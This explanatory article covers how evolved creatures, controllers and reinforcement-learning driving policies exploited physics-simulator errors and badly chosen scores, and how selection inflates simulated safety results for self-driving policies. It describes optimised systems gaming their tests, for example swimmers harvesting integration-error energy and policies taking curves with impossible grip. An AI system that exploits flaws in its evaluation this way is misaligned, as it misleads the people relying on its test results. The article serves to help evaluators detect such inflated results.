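# Simulator exploits in evolved controllers and the reliability of simulated safety tests for self-driving policies

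## What simulation testing of a driving policy involves

A driving policy is a learned program that turns what a self-driving vehicle senses into actions. Developers train and test such policies in simulators, which are computer models of roads, vehicles and traffic, and often cite the results as evidence of safety. Every simulator contains errors. In robotics and artificial-life research, programs meant to learn to walk, jump or swim have repeatedly earned high scores by exploiting errors in the simulated physics instead. People judging a simulated safety result for a vehicle therefore need to know whether it could have a similar cause, which depends on how the test works.

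A driving policy usually takes as input sensor data or an overhead picture of the surroundings, together with the vehicle's own state (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). It outputs steering, throttle and brake commands, or a planned path that a separate controller follows. In the simplest form of training, the developer fits the policy to recorded situations, each paired with what a human driver did in it. Nobody writes a rule for when to brake that testers could read and check, so they have to watch the policy drive.

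Testing on public roads alone is a poor way to show that a driving policy is safe. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) report that a system would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Such driving also exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

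### One cycle of a closed-loop test

The simplest test plays recorded sensor data to the policy and compares its output with what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test, meaning the policy's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. A policy that steers slightly further out of its lane with each decision can do well in this test, because every image still comes from a car that the human driver kept in the middle of the lane. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what it senses next, so the drift accumulates as it would on a road.

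*DecoupleGS* (2026) describes a simulator built from reconstructed street scenes and gives the algorithm for its full cycle. The simulator keeps a list of every object's position and speed, and uses it to render the images that the tested car's cameras would record. The policy receives these images and a navigation command and returns a path, and a vehicle model moves the car along it. For each other vehicle, the simulator finds the neighbours ahead and behind, which can include the tested car, then chooses a lane and an acceleration by rule and moves the vehicle. The clock advances and the cycle repeats until time runs out or there is a collision. The simulator then reports a driving score and the shortest time-to-collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting something.

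Driving scores vary, and a high one need not mean few collisions. The formula used with CARLA, an open-source simulator common in research, appears in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) as

DS = (1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ × Πⱼ Pᵢⱼ

where n is the number of routes or route segments, RCᵢ is the share of route i that the car completed, and each Pᵢⱼ is a penalty factor below one for an offence on that route. A car that covers 80% of a route and commits one offence with a factor of 0.6 earns 0.48. So does a car that covers 48% of it faultlessly. For a safety claim the number of collisions is more informative, and it should appear separately.

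The steps of the cycle often run as separate programs. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, has a driver, a renderer, a traffic simulator, a controller and a physics service, with a central program that coordinates them. Because the parts are separate, one can be replaced while the others stay the same, but each can also introduce its own errors. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaced the renderer and held traffic, physics and starting positions fixed, so any change in the driving had to come from the images.

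### The parts that can be wrong

A driving simulator models vehicle motion in time steps, the intervals of simulated time after which it recomputes positions, speeds and forces. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the simulator takes twenty steps to produce one second of simulated time, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* documentation. The simulator approximates continuous motion through numerical integration, repeatedly using an object's current position and speed to predict where it will be a moment later.

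*Integration Basics*, Fiedler's introduction to game physics, gives figures for the error. A constant force that accelerates an object from rest at 10 metres per second squared should carry it 500 metres in ten seconds. With one-second steps, the simplest method gives 450 metres, because it uses the speed at the start of each step and leaves out the speed gained during it. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it gives 499.5 metres. Shorter steps do not fix every error, however. Fiedler applies the same method, still with steps of a hundredth of a second, to a weight on a stiff spring with a little friction. The weight should come to rest, but in the simulation it swings further and further, gaining energy that no force supplied. Swapping two lines of code, so that the program updates speed before position, fixes this. The second error is more worrying as a source of exploits, because a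 program rewarded for distance or speed could use the extra energy.

Driving simulators take precautions against this. CARLA splits each time step into shorter physics steps and recommends keeping these below 0.01 seconds. Its graphs show that with longer steps, a speed that should stay constant starts to vary. Other simulators leave out forces almost entirely. *DecoupleGS* moves the tested car with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. The model calculates the car's path from steering and speed, so the car cannot skid.

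Contact is harder to simulate than free motion. A contact force stops two solid objects from occupying the same space. Real objects push on each other as soon as they touch, but a simulator checks for contact only once per time step. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, or 14 in 0.01, so two objects that were apart at one step may overlap at the next. The simulator must then calculate a force to separate them. If the force is too weak, they sink into each other, and if it is too strong, they gain energy and fly apart. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, write that simulators of this kind cannot avoid some overlap without computationally demanding corrections, and found that several common approximations can severely widen the difference between simulated and real robots. According to *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulating collisions,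 engines commonly gain speed by relaxing the rule against overlap and accepting some unphysical penetration. The justification given in the documentation of MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research, is that real materials also give a little, but its *Computation* chapter also contains a criticism of "poorly-documented shortcuts" in many popular engines. In a driving test, the tyres are in contact with the road all the time. Contact with anything else usually ends the run, so detecting a collision matters more than calculating its force, and a collision that the simulator misses is recorded as a pass.

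Simulated road users behave more simply than people. Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators either move them by rules, such as one that sets a following car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, or repeat recorded movements. Under the second method, called log replay, the other vehicles do not react to the tested vehicle. Vehicles moved by rules do react, and they reproduce average traffic reasonably well, but they miss much of the variety among individual drivers.

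Simulated sensor images can also affect the test result. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well UniAD, a published driving policy, detected surrounding objects in real photographs and in simulated images of the same scenes. Its detection score was 0.380 on the photographs and 0.265 on the best of the simulated images. A policy can fail in such a simulator because it misses a car it would have detected on the road. It could also pass because the simulated scene lacks the glare or clutter that would have confused it.

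Timing errors are easier to overlook, since nothing on the screen looks wrong. In the standard CARLA test, the simulated world pauses while the policy computes and then advances by one fixed step, so a policy that needs a full second to decide drives as though it had decided instantly. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. Its own policy had a driving score of 80.30 out of 100 and took about 0.11 seconds per decision. A rival, UniDrive-WM, scored 79.31 but took 2.5 seconds, more than twenty times as long. Because the simulator paused for both, the delay did not lower the slower policy's score. A simulator can also move vehicles more often than it lets the policy act. In *BoschDreams-7V* (2026), vehicles move ten times a second, but the policy may act only every 0.8 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres. This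 puts the policy at an unrealistic disadvantage if the real vehicle would let it act more often.

Finally, the choice of scenarios can spoil a test even if the physics is perfect. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, or 33 kilometres in total, made up of staged difficulties such as cut-ins and emergency braking. AlpaSim came with roughly 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. A collision rate measured on either set applies only to that set. Converting it to a rate per kilometre of ordinary road requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs there.

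Some of these parts affect test results more than others. Li and colleagues replaced one component of their simulator at a time and counted the runs whose outcome flipped between collision and no collision. Replacing the traffic with a few rule-driven vehicles flipped about half of the runs and raised UniAD's score from 0.44 to 0.59, though not all of this was due to the vehicles' behaviour, since there were also fewer of them. Removing the step that repairs damaged images flipped 10 to 15%. A coarser road surface or a car without suspension made no difference beyond the variation between repeated runs. These results come from one simulator with mostly flat roads and no ice, and the order might well be different on a wet mountain road. Still, they suggest that a reader who knows the exploits from robot physics should also look for problems outside the physics.

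### False confidence, false alarms and dependence

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. It can mislead a tester in two ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues use "false confidence" for a simulated pass where the real vehicle would fail, and "false alarm" for a simulated failure that the real vehicle would not show.

False confidence is the more dangerous error, because it can put a vehicle on the road with a defect that the test was supposed to find. False alarms also do harm, because engineers spend time on defects that do not exist and can miss the real ones. Li and colleagues ran four policies under log replay, and between 39 and 47% of the runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into the back of a tested car that had slowed or left its recorded path. When the other vehicles could react,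 collisions that were not the policy's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. The 195 collisions were probably false alarms, since it is hard to believe that so many real drivers would fail to brake, but this is not proven because both sets of runs were simulated. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so that the collision rate looks right even though the test is wrong about which situations are dangerous.

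An inaccuracy in a simulator is more likely to make a test result wrong when the policy has come to depend on it. Suppose the simulated tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.9, while the real road offers 0.8. Braking from 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 10.9 metres and the real one in 12.3. A cautious policy that stops five metres short of an obstacle in simulation will stop about 3.6 metres short on the road, so its simulated pass is still correct. A policy whose training rewarded quick journeys may have learned to brake so late that it stops only one metre short in simulation. It also passes, but on the road it hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h.

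The second policy's behaviour is a small simulator exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well only because of an error in the simulator. It can arise without any intention, because training favours whatever scores well. If braking late saves time and carries no penalty in the simulator, training will favour it. Choosing the best scorer among many candidates has the same effect. An ordinary inaccuracy can affect any candidate's score, but selection picks out the candidates it happens to help, so the winner's score may be less trustworthy than the average candidate's.

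A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies simulator settings such as friction, mass or delay during training or testing. If grip ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 from run to run, a policy that always brakes as if grip were 0.9 will no longer score well. The method covers only the settings that somebody thought to vary.

### An invented test report

Published results of this kind are often brief. *FlashDrive* (2026), which speeds up a driving policy's computation, reports that on 100 AlpaSim clips the faster version had a collision rate of 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original, and concludes that the speed-up does not compromise safety. Comparing two versions within one simulator is a fairly modest use of simulation, and safety claims for deployment rely on the simulator more heavily.

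In an invented example, a developer trains 100 candidate policies, runs them in a closed-loop simulator, and selects one. The selected policy collides in 4 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. In its report, the developer cites this 0.04% collision rate to support putting the policy on public roads.

Anyone using the figure of 4 collisions in 10,000 runs must decide whether it is evidence about real roads at all and, if so, how much it can support. An engineer can replay the four collisions in an afternoon to check for false alarms. Any collisions the simulator missed would be among the other 9,996 runs, which look like successes, and ten missed collisions would raise the true count from 4 to 14.

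## How evolved creatures and controllers exploited physics simulators

The best-known simulated successes that turned out to depend on simulator errors come from evolutionary search. A program creates a population of random candidates, runs each one in a simulator, and scores it with a formula written by the researcher, called the fitness function. It keeps the best scorers, copies and combines them with small random changes to make new candidates, and repeats the cycle. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, used this method to produce animated creatures made of blocks that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light. He typically worked with 300 creatures at a time, kept the best fifth of each generation and ran up to 100 generations, so a long run tested more than 20,000 creatures. The fitness function for swimming measured speed, so a creature pushed through the water by a physics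 error scored as well as one that paddled at the same speed.

Stories of evolved creatures and controllers exploiting simulator errors spread mostly by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collected accounts from the people who had run the experiments. Several of the accounts are detailed enough to show what went wrong inside the simulator.

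### Energy from integration errors

Sims's simulator at first used the explicit Euler method, which made Fiedler's spring swing further and further. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but its errors built up when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, so that these errors gave them energy their muscles hadn't supplied and they swam at unrealistic speeds.

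A simplified case shows why the twitching had to be fast. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, speed v and angular frequency ω, which measures how quickly it swings back and forth in radians per second. With a time step of h, the explicit Euler method calculates

x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

The energy of the weight, per kilogram, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it stays constant. Putting the new position and speed into this formula gives

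E_new = E × (1 + (ωh)²)

so the simulated energy grows at every step, wherever the weight happens to be. At 20 radians per second, or about three swings a second, and a time step of 0.01 seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.04. After one second, or 100 steps, it has grown about 50-fold. With a time step of 0.001 seconds the growth over the same second is about 1.5-fold. A slow movement of 2 radians per second gains only 4% even with the longer step, so a researcher who tried out the simulator with slow movements would have seen almost nothing wrong.

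The error could have been visible even with water resistance. In the same example, with steps of 0.01 seconds, the weakest drag that stops the simulated weight's swings from growing would remove 98% of a real oscillator's energy within a second. With any less drag, the swings keep growing.

Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step to match. According to Lehman and colleagues, after he fixed this and similar faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. He warned other researchers that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak, even rounding errors.

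### Errors in contact

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different part of the program, the code that handles collisions. When a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in this code threw the creature into the air. A similar fault appeared during the development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots. Players built walls so that the robots would learn to go around them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and let them climb the walls. Years later, navigation agents trained in simulated buildings learned to slide along the walls.

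A contact error in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) also involved the time step. The researchers evolved soft robots out of several materials, partly because creatures with rigid parts had stopped becoming more complex. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body, with shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Some robots then shrank to a few cells, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped for. The simulator gave these robots long steps, so their lowest cells could sink into the ground before it registered any contact. It then pushed the cells back up, and the energy from these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

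The amount of energy can be surprisingly large. Suppose a body of 1 kg is moving down at 1 metre per second, which gives it 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, and the simulator checks for contact every 0.01 seconds. If the body is just above the ground at one check, it is a centimetre below the surface at the next, and nothing has slowed it on the way. Many simulators treat contact as a stiff spring that pushes overlapping objects apart. With a stiffness k of 100,000 newtons per metre and an overlap x of one centimetre, the spring holds

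½kx² = ½ × 100,000 × 0.01² = 5 joules

and returns them to the body, which had only a tenth of that when it arrived. A real surface of the same stiffness would have stopped the body after about 3 millimetres and could have given back no more than the 0.5 joules it had absorbed. In the simulation the body never did the work of compressing the spring, but it receives the energy all the same.

The energy is proportional to the square of the overlap, so a time step ten times shorter cuts the energy a hundredfold, to 0.05 joules. The 5-joule figure also assumes that the simulator calculates the spring's push accurately after detecting the overlap. A cruder simulator that applied the initial force of 1,000 newtons for the whole next step would send the body up at 9 metres per second, with about 40 joules.

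A body gains less than this if it reaches the ground shortly before a check, because it has less time to sink. A robot whose vibration was synchronised with the checks could gain close to the maximum at every bounce, so selection would favour that rhythm.

Cheney and colleagues fixed the problem by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator set its time step. The link between body and time step is worth looking for in other simulators, because it let the design of a robot's body determine how coarsely the simulator tested it. With a fixed time step, a candidate can still exploit numerical errors by moving fast, as Sims's swimmers did, but it cannot make the step longer.

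### A force that rolled over to zero

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to stop landing aircraft. Each aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure every 10 metres as the cable runs out. The aircraft weigh 4 to 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program must stop them within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceeding limits on the force at the hook.

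According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's early work in 1997 involved evolving programs to brake landing aircraft with a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store. A computer reserves a fixed amount of memory for each number, and in the simplest case a number that exceeds it starts again from zero, like a mileage counter that passes all nines. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded the enormous force as zero, and the program earned a perfect score for a landing that appeared to put no force on the hook, cable or pilot.

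A short calculation would have shown that a recorded force of zero was impossible. To stop from 100 metres per second within 335 metres, an aircraft has to decelerate at about 1.5 g on average, whatever the program does.

The results Feldt published in 1998 are much less impressive and easier to believe. He evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. On average, the programs succeeded in 87% of landings, and the best one failed 392 times. The simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretch of the tape, so even these results are weak evidence of how the programs would perform on a real runway.

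The experiment also illustrates how thoroughly evolutionary search can explore a simulator. Each run tested 1,000 programs per generation for 200 generations, with 25 landings per program, for a total of five million simulated landings. An error that affected one landing in a million would probably turn up, and if it raised a program's score, selection would multiply that program. Optimisation pressure (how strongly training or selection has favoured behaviour that scores well in a given simulator) was high here.

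The 10,000 test landings were a good way to check whether a program had just been lucky with its 25, but they couldn't reveal errors in the simulator because they ran in the same one. Feldt called an error-free evaluation environment crucial, since every program depends on it.

### Badly chosen scores

Some of the most famous stories about evolved creatures involve no simulator error. Sims scored his walking creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. Their speed was physically realistic, since the tip of a real two-metre pole hits the ground at nearly 8 metres per second when it topples. But the score rewarded speed from any source, and Sims wanted walking or crawling. He corrected this by letting each creature collapse and settle before he began to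 measure.

Peter Krcah, who bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, also had to correct his score. He first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. These had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

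A badly chosen score can be distinguished from a simulator exploit by imagining the same behaviour in a perfect simulator. The toppling creature would still score well there, but the twitching swimmer would not. The two problems need different remedies. A driving policy that avoids collisions by waiting forever at a busy junction would do the same on a real road, so better physics would not help, and a comparison with a real car would show no discrepancy.

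Some cases are harder to classify. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues class this as a badly chosen score, but the model also gave the wrong energy for an arrangement that nobody had thought to rule out. The physicists patched the model, then ended the collaboration when the next results violated another physical law. The model had passed its tests on ordinary arrangements of atoms, but nothing limited the search to those.

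A simulator error can also make a task harder. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when the search began to take five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, but the evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

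### Evolved controllers on a real robot

None of these creatures and controllers were tested outside simulation, so we can only infer that they would fail in reality, though the inference is usually safe. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested whether controllers evolved in simulation would work on a real robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had predicted that programs which worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. Others hoped that programs would transfer better if the simulation was based on careful measurements and included a realistic amount of random noise.

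The three researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, fitted a mathematical model to the results, and used the model to build a simulation. In the simulation they evolved small neural networks for two tasks. One was to move around a 50-centimetre square arena quickly and in straight lines without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The other was to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

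For each task they used three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They ran the search five times at each level, for 30 runs in all, and then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera. They marked each network out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it. The averages were as follows.

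| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

In both tasks, the match between simulation and reality was best with realistic noise, and one light-seeking network behaved identically in the two as far as the researchers could see. Every case showed some similarity, a much better result than Brooks had predicted. The marks are rough evidence, however, because the researchers gave them by eye to their own networks, each group had only five, and the groups overlap.

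The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One network, evolved without noise, scored well in simulation by steering the robot around the room in turns of exactly ninety degrees. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit. The network did not respond to obstacles on one side, which had not mattered while the turns were exact, and the robot ran into things.

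A light-seeking network evolved with double noise came to depend on that noise, which is meant to keep controllers from depending on a simulator's details. It scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely this matched reality. The network used two light sensors, one on each side, and both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. In simulation, the exaggerated noise repeatedly raised both readings at once, which drove the robot forwards. This hardly ever happened on the real Khepera, so the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed away into the wall.

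Both networks came from runs with only 1,000 evaluations, far fewer than Feldt used, so producing an exploit does not always take much optimisation pressure. Jakobi and colleagues thought the Khepera was probably far simpler to simulate accurately than many other robots, and they expected their approach to become less practical for robots that interact with their surroundings in more complex ways.

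Other early attempts at transfer had mixed results. Miglino and colleagues evolved controllers in a very crude model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Nolfi and colleagues' controllers transferred poorly to a Khepera robot at first, but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself. Yamauchi and Beer's controllers for a larger robot behaved much as they had in simulation, but were slightly less successful. Later researchers penalised controllers during the search if they seemed likely to transfer badly.

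By 2015, Cully and colleagues had evolved a large collection of different gaits in simulation to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. When the real robot broke a leg, it chose among these gaits by physically trying some of them, and it took less than two minutes to find one that worked.

Exploits of this kind can also occur on real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. However, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Selection had favoured whatever worked under the test conditions, which were narrower than anyone had intended.

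### The record as evidence

The collection by Lehman and colleagues shows that simulator exploits have occurred repeatedly, in different laboratories and with different software. It cannot show how often they occur, because nobody counted the experiments in which no exploit appeared. The organisers asked for stories on mailing lists and picked 32 of the 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Only a handful of the 32 concern physics simulators, and others are about evolved art or computer programs.

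There is probably also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who find an exploit usually fix the simulator, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, which leaves the exploit out of the literature. We can't tell from a set of volunteered stories which bias is larger.

Most of the creatures were never meant to be built. Sims was making computer animation, where motion that looks right matters more than accurate prediction. There were exceptions. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a survey of the projects that followed his, lists one by Lipson and Pollack, who built real robots from evolved crawlers. Their simulator assumed movement so slow that momentum hardly matters, so a creature would gain little by twitching.

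Many of the exploits looked absurd when watched, such as a creature that leapt into the air after knocking its own corners together. Sims even collected footage of unexpected cheating as bloopers. Lehman and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, but this would not have caught every exploit. Feldt became suspicious because of the scores, and the Khepera robot that turned exactly ninety degrees at every corner must have looked like a competent driver until it ran on a real floor.

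## Deciding whether a driving policy could have exploited its simulator

An error in a simulator can shape a driving policy only through training or selection. The first check on a simulated safety result therefore requires no physics. Before examining the simulator, an evaluator can ask the developer whether the policy was trained in it and whether anyone used the policy's simulated scores to choose or adjust it. If neither happened, the policy may still get a wrong score, but it has had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors.

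### Four ways to meet a simulator

| How the policy met the testing simulator | Pressure to exploit its errors | Effect of its errors on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in it by reinforcement learning | High | Mostly flattering |
| Trained in a different simulator | Low, except for errors that both share | Either way, but shared errors mostly flatter |
| Trained on real driving and only tested in it | None | Either way |
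| Trained on real driving, then selected or tuned by its scores | Grows with the number of candidates and the amount of tuning | Flattering on average |

Reinforcement learning works much like evolutionary search. The policy drives in simulation and collects points called rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more points more likely. Driving policies trained this way have also exploited physics errors. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies for the Estonian city of Tartu by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars. In early experiments, the cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip. On a curve with a 20-metre radius, a real car with a friction coefficient of 1 starts to slide at about 50 km/h. A policy could have taken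 that curve at 80 km/h, and the simulator would have recorded a fast run with no loss of control. The researchers then added a grip limit.

Testing a policy on new scenes does not help if the simulator stays the same. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded street scenes, has about 103,000 frames for training and 12,000 for testing. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the benchmark's score both to construct the training reward and to evaluate the result. In training and test scenes alike, the same kinematic bicycle model moves the car, and the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. If the model lets the car turn too sharply in training, it also does so in testing. Feldt's 10,000 test landings had the same weakness.

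The question also applies to a learned world model, a simulator that is a neural network trained to predict the next events or images. The Chinese car maker XPeng has one that generates video for seven cameras, and according to *X-World 1.6* (2026) it supports both closed-loop tests and reinforcement learning. Anyone given a score from such a simulator should ask whether the policy also trained in it.

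A policy trained in one simulator and tested in another cannot have adapted to errors that only the second contains. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy through 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in their own simulator, Gigaflow. They report that it then achieved state-of-the-art results on three independent benchmarks, which an exploit that works only in Gigaflow could hardly explain. They also report an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, but this figure is less reliable as a forecast. Sisask and colleagues describe the long test behind it as a self-play evaluation, so the policy was sharing the road with copies of itself, as it had in training.

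*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success. Its policy trained only in the team's own simulator and ranked first on two outside benchmarks, although some of the training maps came from the same data set as one of the benchmarks.

Moving to a second simulator can expose a dependence on the first. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied, during training, how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands. Even then, the policy that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29 for driving on one set of CARLA routes, against 93 for Gigaflow's. Much of the gap was unrelated to physics. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in rules, because CARLA penalises a car that has passed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns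 red. In the other 16%, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the training simulator penalised only crossing the line. This manoeuvre would earn the same reward in a perfect simulator, so it exploits a badly chosen score, not the simulator. CARLA exposed it by applying a different rule.

Two simulators can also share an error, so testing a policy in a second simulator can expose errors only in the parts that differ. According to *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026), simulators built for fast reinforcement learning rely on simplified vehicle models, and a kinematic model assumes that tyres never slip. A policy trained in one simulator with a kinematic model and tested in another would have the same unrealistic grip in both.

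Policies trained purely on recordings of human driving are the easiest to judge. If nobody used the simulator to train or choose the policy, there is no particular reason to expect the simulator's errors to favour it. Those errors can still be large, and they may make the score too high or too low. Li and colleagues' simulated images made UniAD worse at detecting objects, which would tend to lower its score, while sparser, rule-driven traffic raised it.

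That changes as soon as the developer picks the policy by its simulated score. Outsiders can find this selection hard to see, because it includes abandoned designs, different training settings and the many versions saved during one training run. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a simple precaution. Its main results average the final versions from five training runs with different random starting points, so nobody could pick the version that happened to score best.

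Many policies learn from both human driving and simulation. *OPTED* (2026) starts with a policy that imitates human drivers, then has it drive in a simulator with rendered images while a teacher corrects it. The teacher is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning in another simulator without images. If the teacher learned to rely on an error in its simulator, the student could learn to do the same. Such teachers can get a lot of practice, as in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), where the teacher trained for 25 billion simulated steps. A developer could truthfully say that the student learned from human driving without mentioning the training in simulation, which is what matters for this check.

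### How selection makes a score too good

In the invented test report, a developer ran 100 candidate policies and selected one. To see the effect of selection alone, suppose that all 100 are equally safe and would truly collide in 5 of every 1,000 scenarios. Suppose also that the simulator's errors in estimating this rate follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000. About two-thirds of the candidates then get a rate between 4 and 6 per 1,000.

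A candidate chosen at random would get the right rate on average. The developer instead chooses the lowest rate, and the lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The winner therefore appears to collide about

5 − 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 times per 1,000 scenarios,

half its true rate. No candidate cheated, and the simulator was unbiased across the whole group. With 10 candidates the winner would appear at about 3.5, and with 1,000 at about 1.8.

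The report's actual figure was 4 collisions in 10,000 runs, or 0.4 per 1,000. If 100 candidates each had a true rate of 2.9 collisions per 1,000 runs, the same simulator error would give the best-scoring one a rate of about 0.4, so its true rate would be about seven times the reported one.

More runs do not solve the problem, because the simulator is equally wrong about a candidate in every run and averaging doesn't remove that error. With 10,000 runs per candidate, a rate of 5 per 1,000 means about 50 collisions, give or take 7, so chance adds an error of about 0.7 per 1,000. Combined with the simulator's error, that makes about 1.2, and the winner now appears at 1.9. With a million runs each, chance error almost disappears and the winner appears at 2.5 again, still half the true rate.

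Testing the winner again on 10,000 new scenarios takes fewer resources, and it removes the part of the winner's advantage that came from lucky scenarios. The winner's rate would rise from 1.9 to just under 3. About two-thirds of the bias would remain, because the new scenarios run in the same simulator.

Real candidates are not equally safe, so selection usually does some good. If σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors and τ that of the candidates' true rates, and both follow bell curves, then the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is on average

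τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When both are 1 per 1,000, the winner appears to collide about 1.5 times per 1,000 but truly collides about 3.2 times. It is better than the average candidate, but by only half as much as it appears. When the candidates are nearly equal, τ is small and almost all of the winner's apparent advantage is error. This is a concern on mature benchmarks. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* calls the first NAVSIM test set largely saturated, with the top methods above 90 points, so small errors could easily decide which one wins. Margins can be thin even within one project. In *DriveZero* (2026), four versions of a self-play policy averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six closed-loop evaluations.

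The calculation assumes that the simulator's errors differ independently from candidate to candidate. If all 100 candidates are close relatives, the simulator will probably misjudge them in similar ways, leaving smaller differences in error for selection to favor. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the winner appears at about 3.75. The shared part still shifts the score in an unknown direction.

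Reinforcement learning can produce a larger bias than this because it does not depend on a candidate scoring well by chance. If braking slightly later increases the reward slightly, training pushes the policy to brake later still, until the reward stops rising. We cannot estimate the size of this bias by multiplying a standard deviation by 2.5.

### Estimating the bias by training rival policies

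Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the same effect the simulation optimisation bias. They use domain randomisation, drawing the simulator's settings at random from a chosen range. For a policy θ and settings ξ, J(θ, ξ) is the expected score. What the developer wants is a high average over the whole range, J(θ). Training can use only n drawn sets of settings, so it maximises

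Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ)

instead. The bias is the difference between the best score on the drawn settings, averaged over many possible draws, and the best average score that any policy can reach over the whole range:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ).

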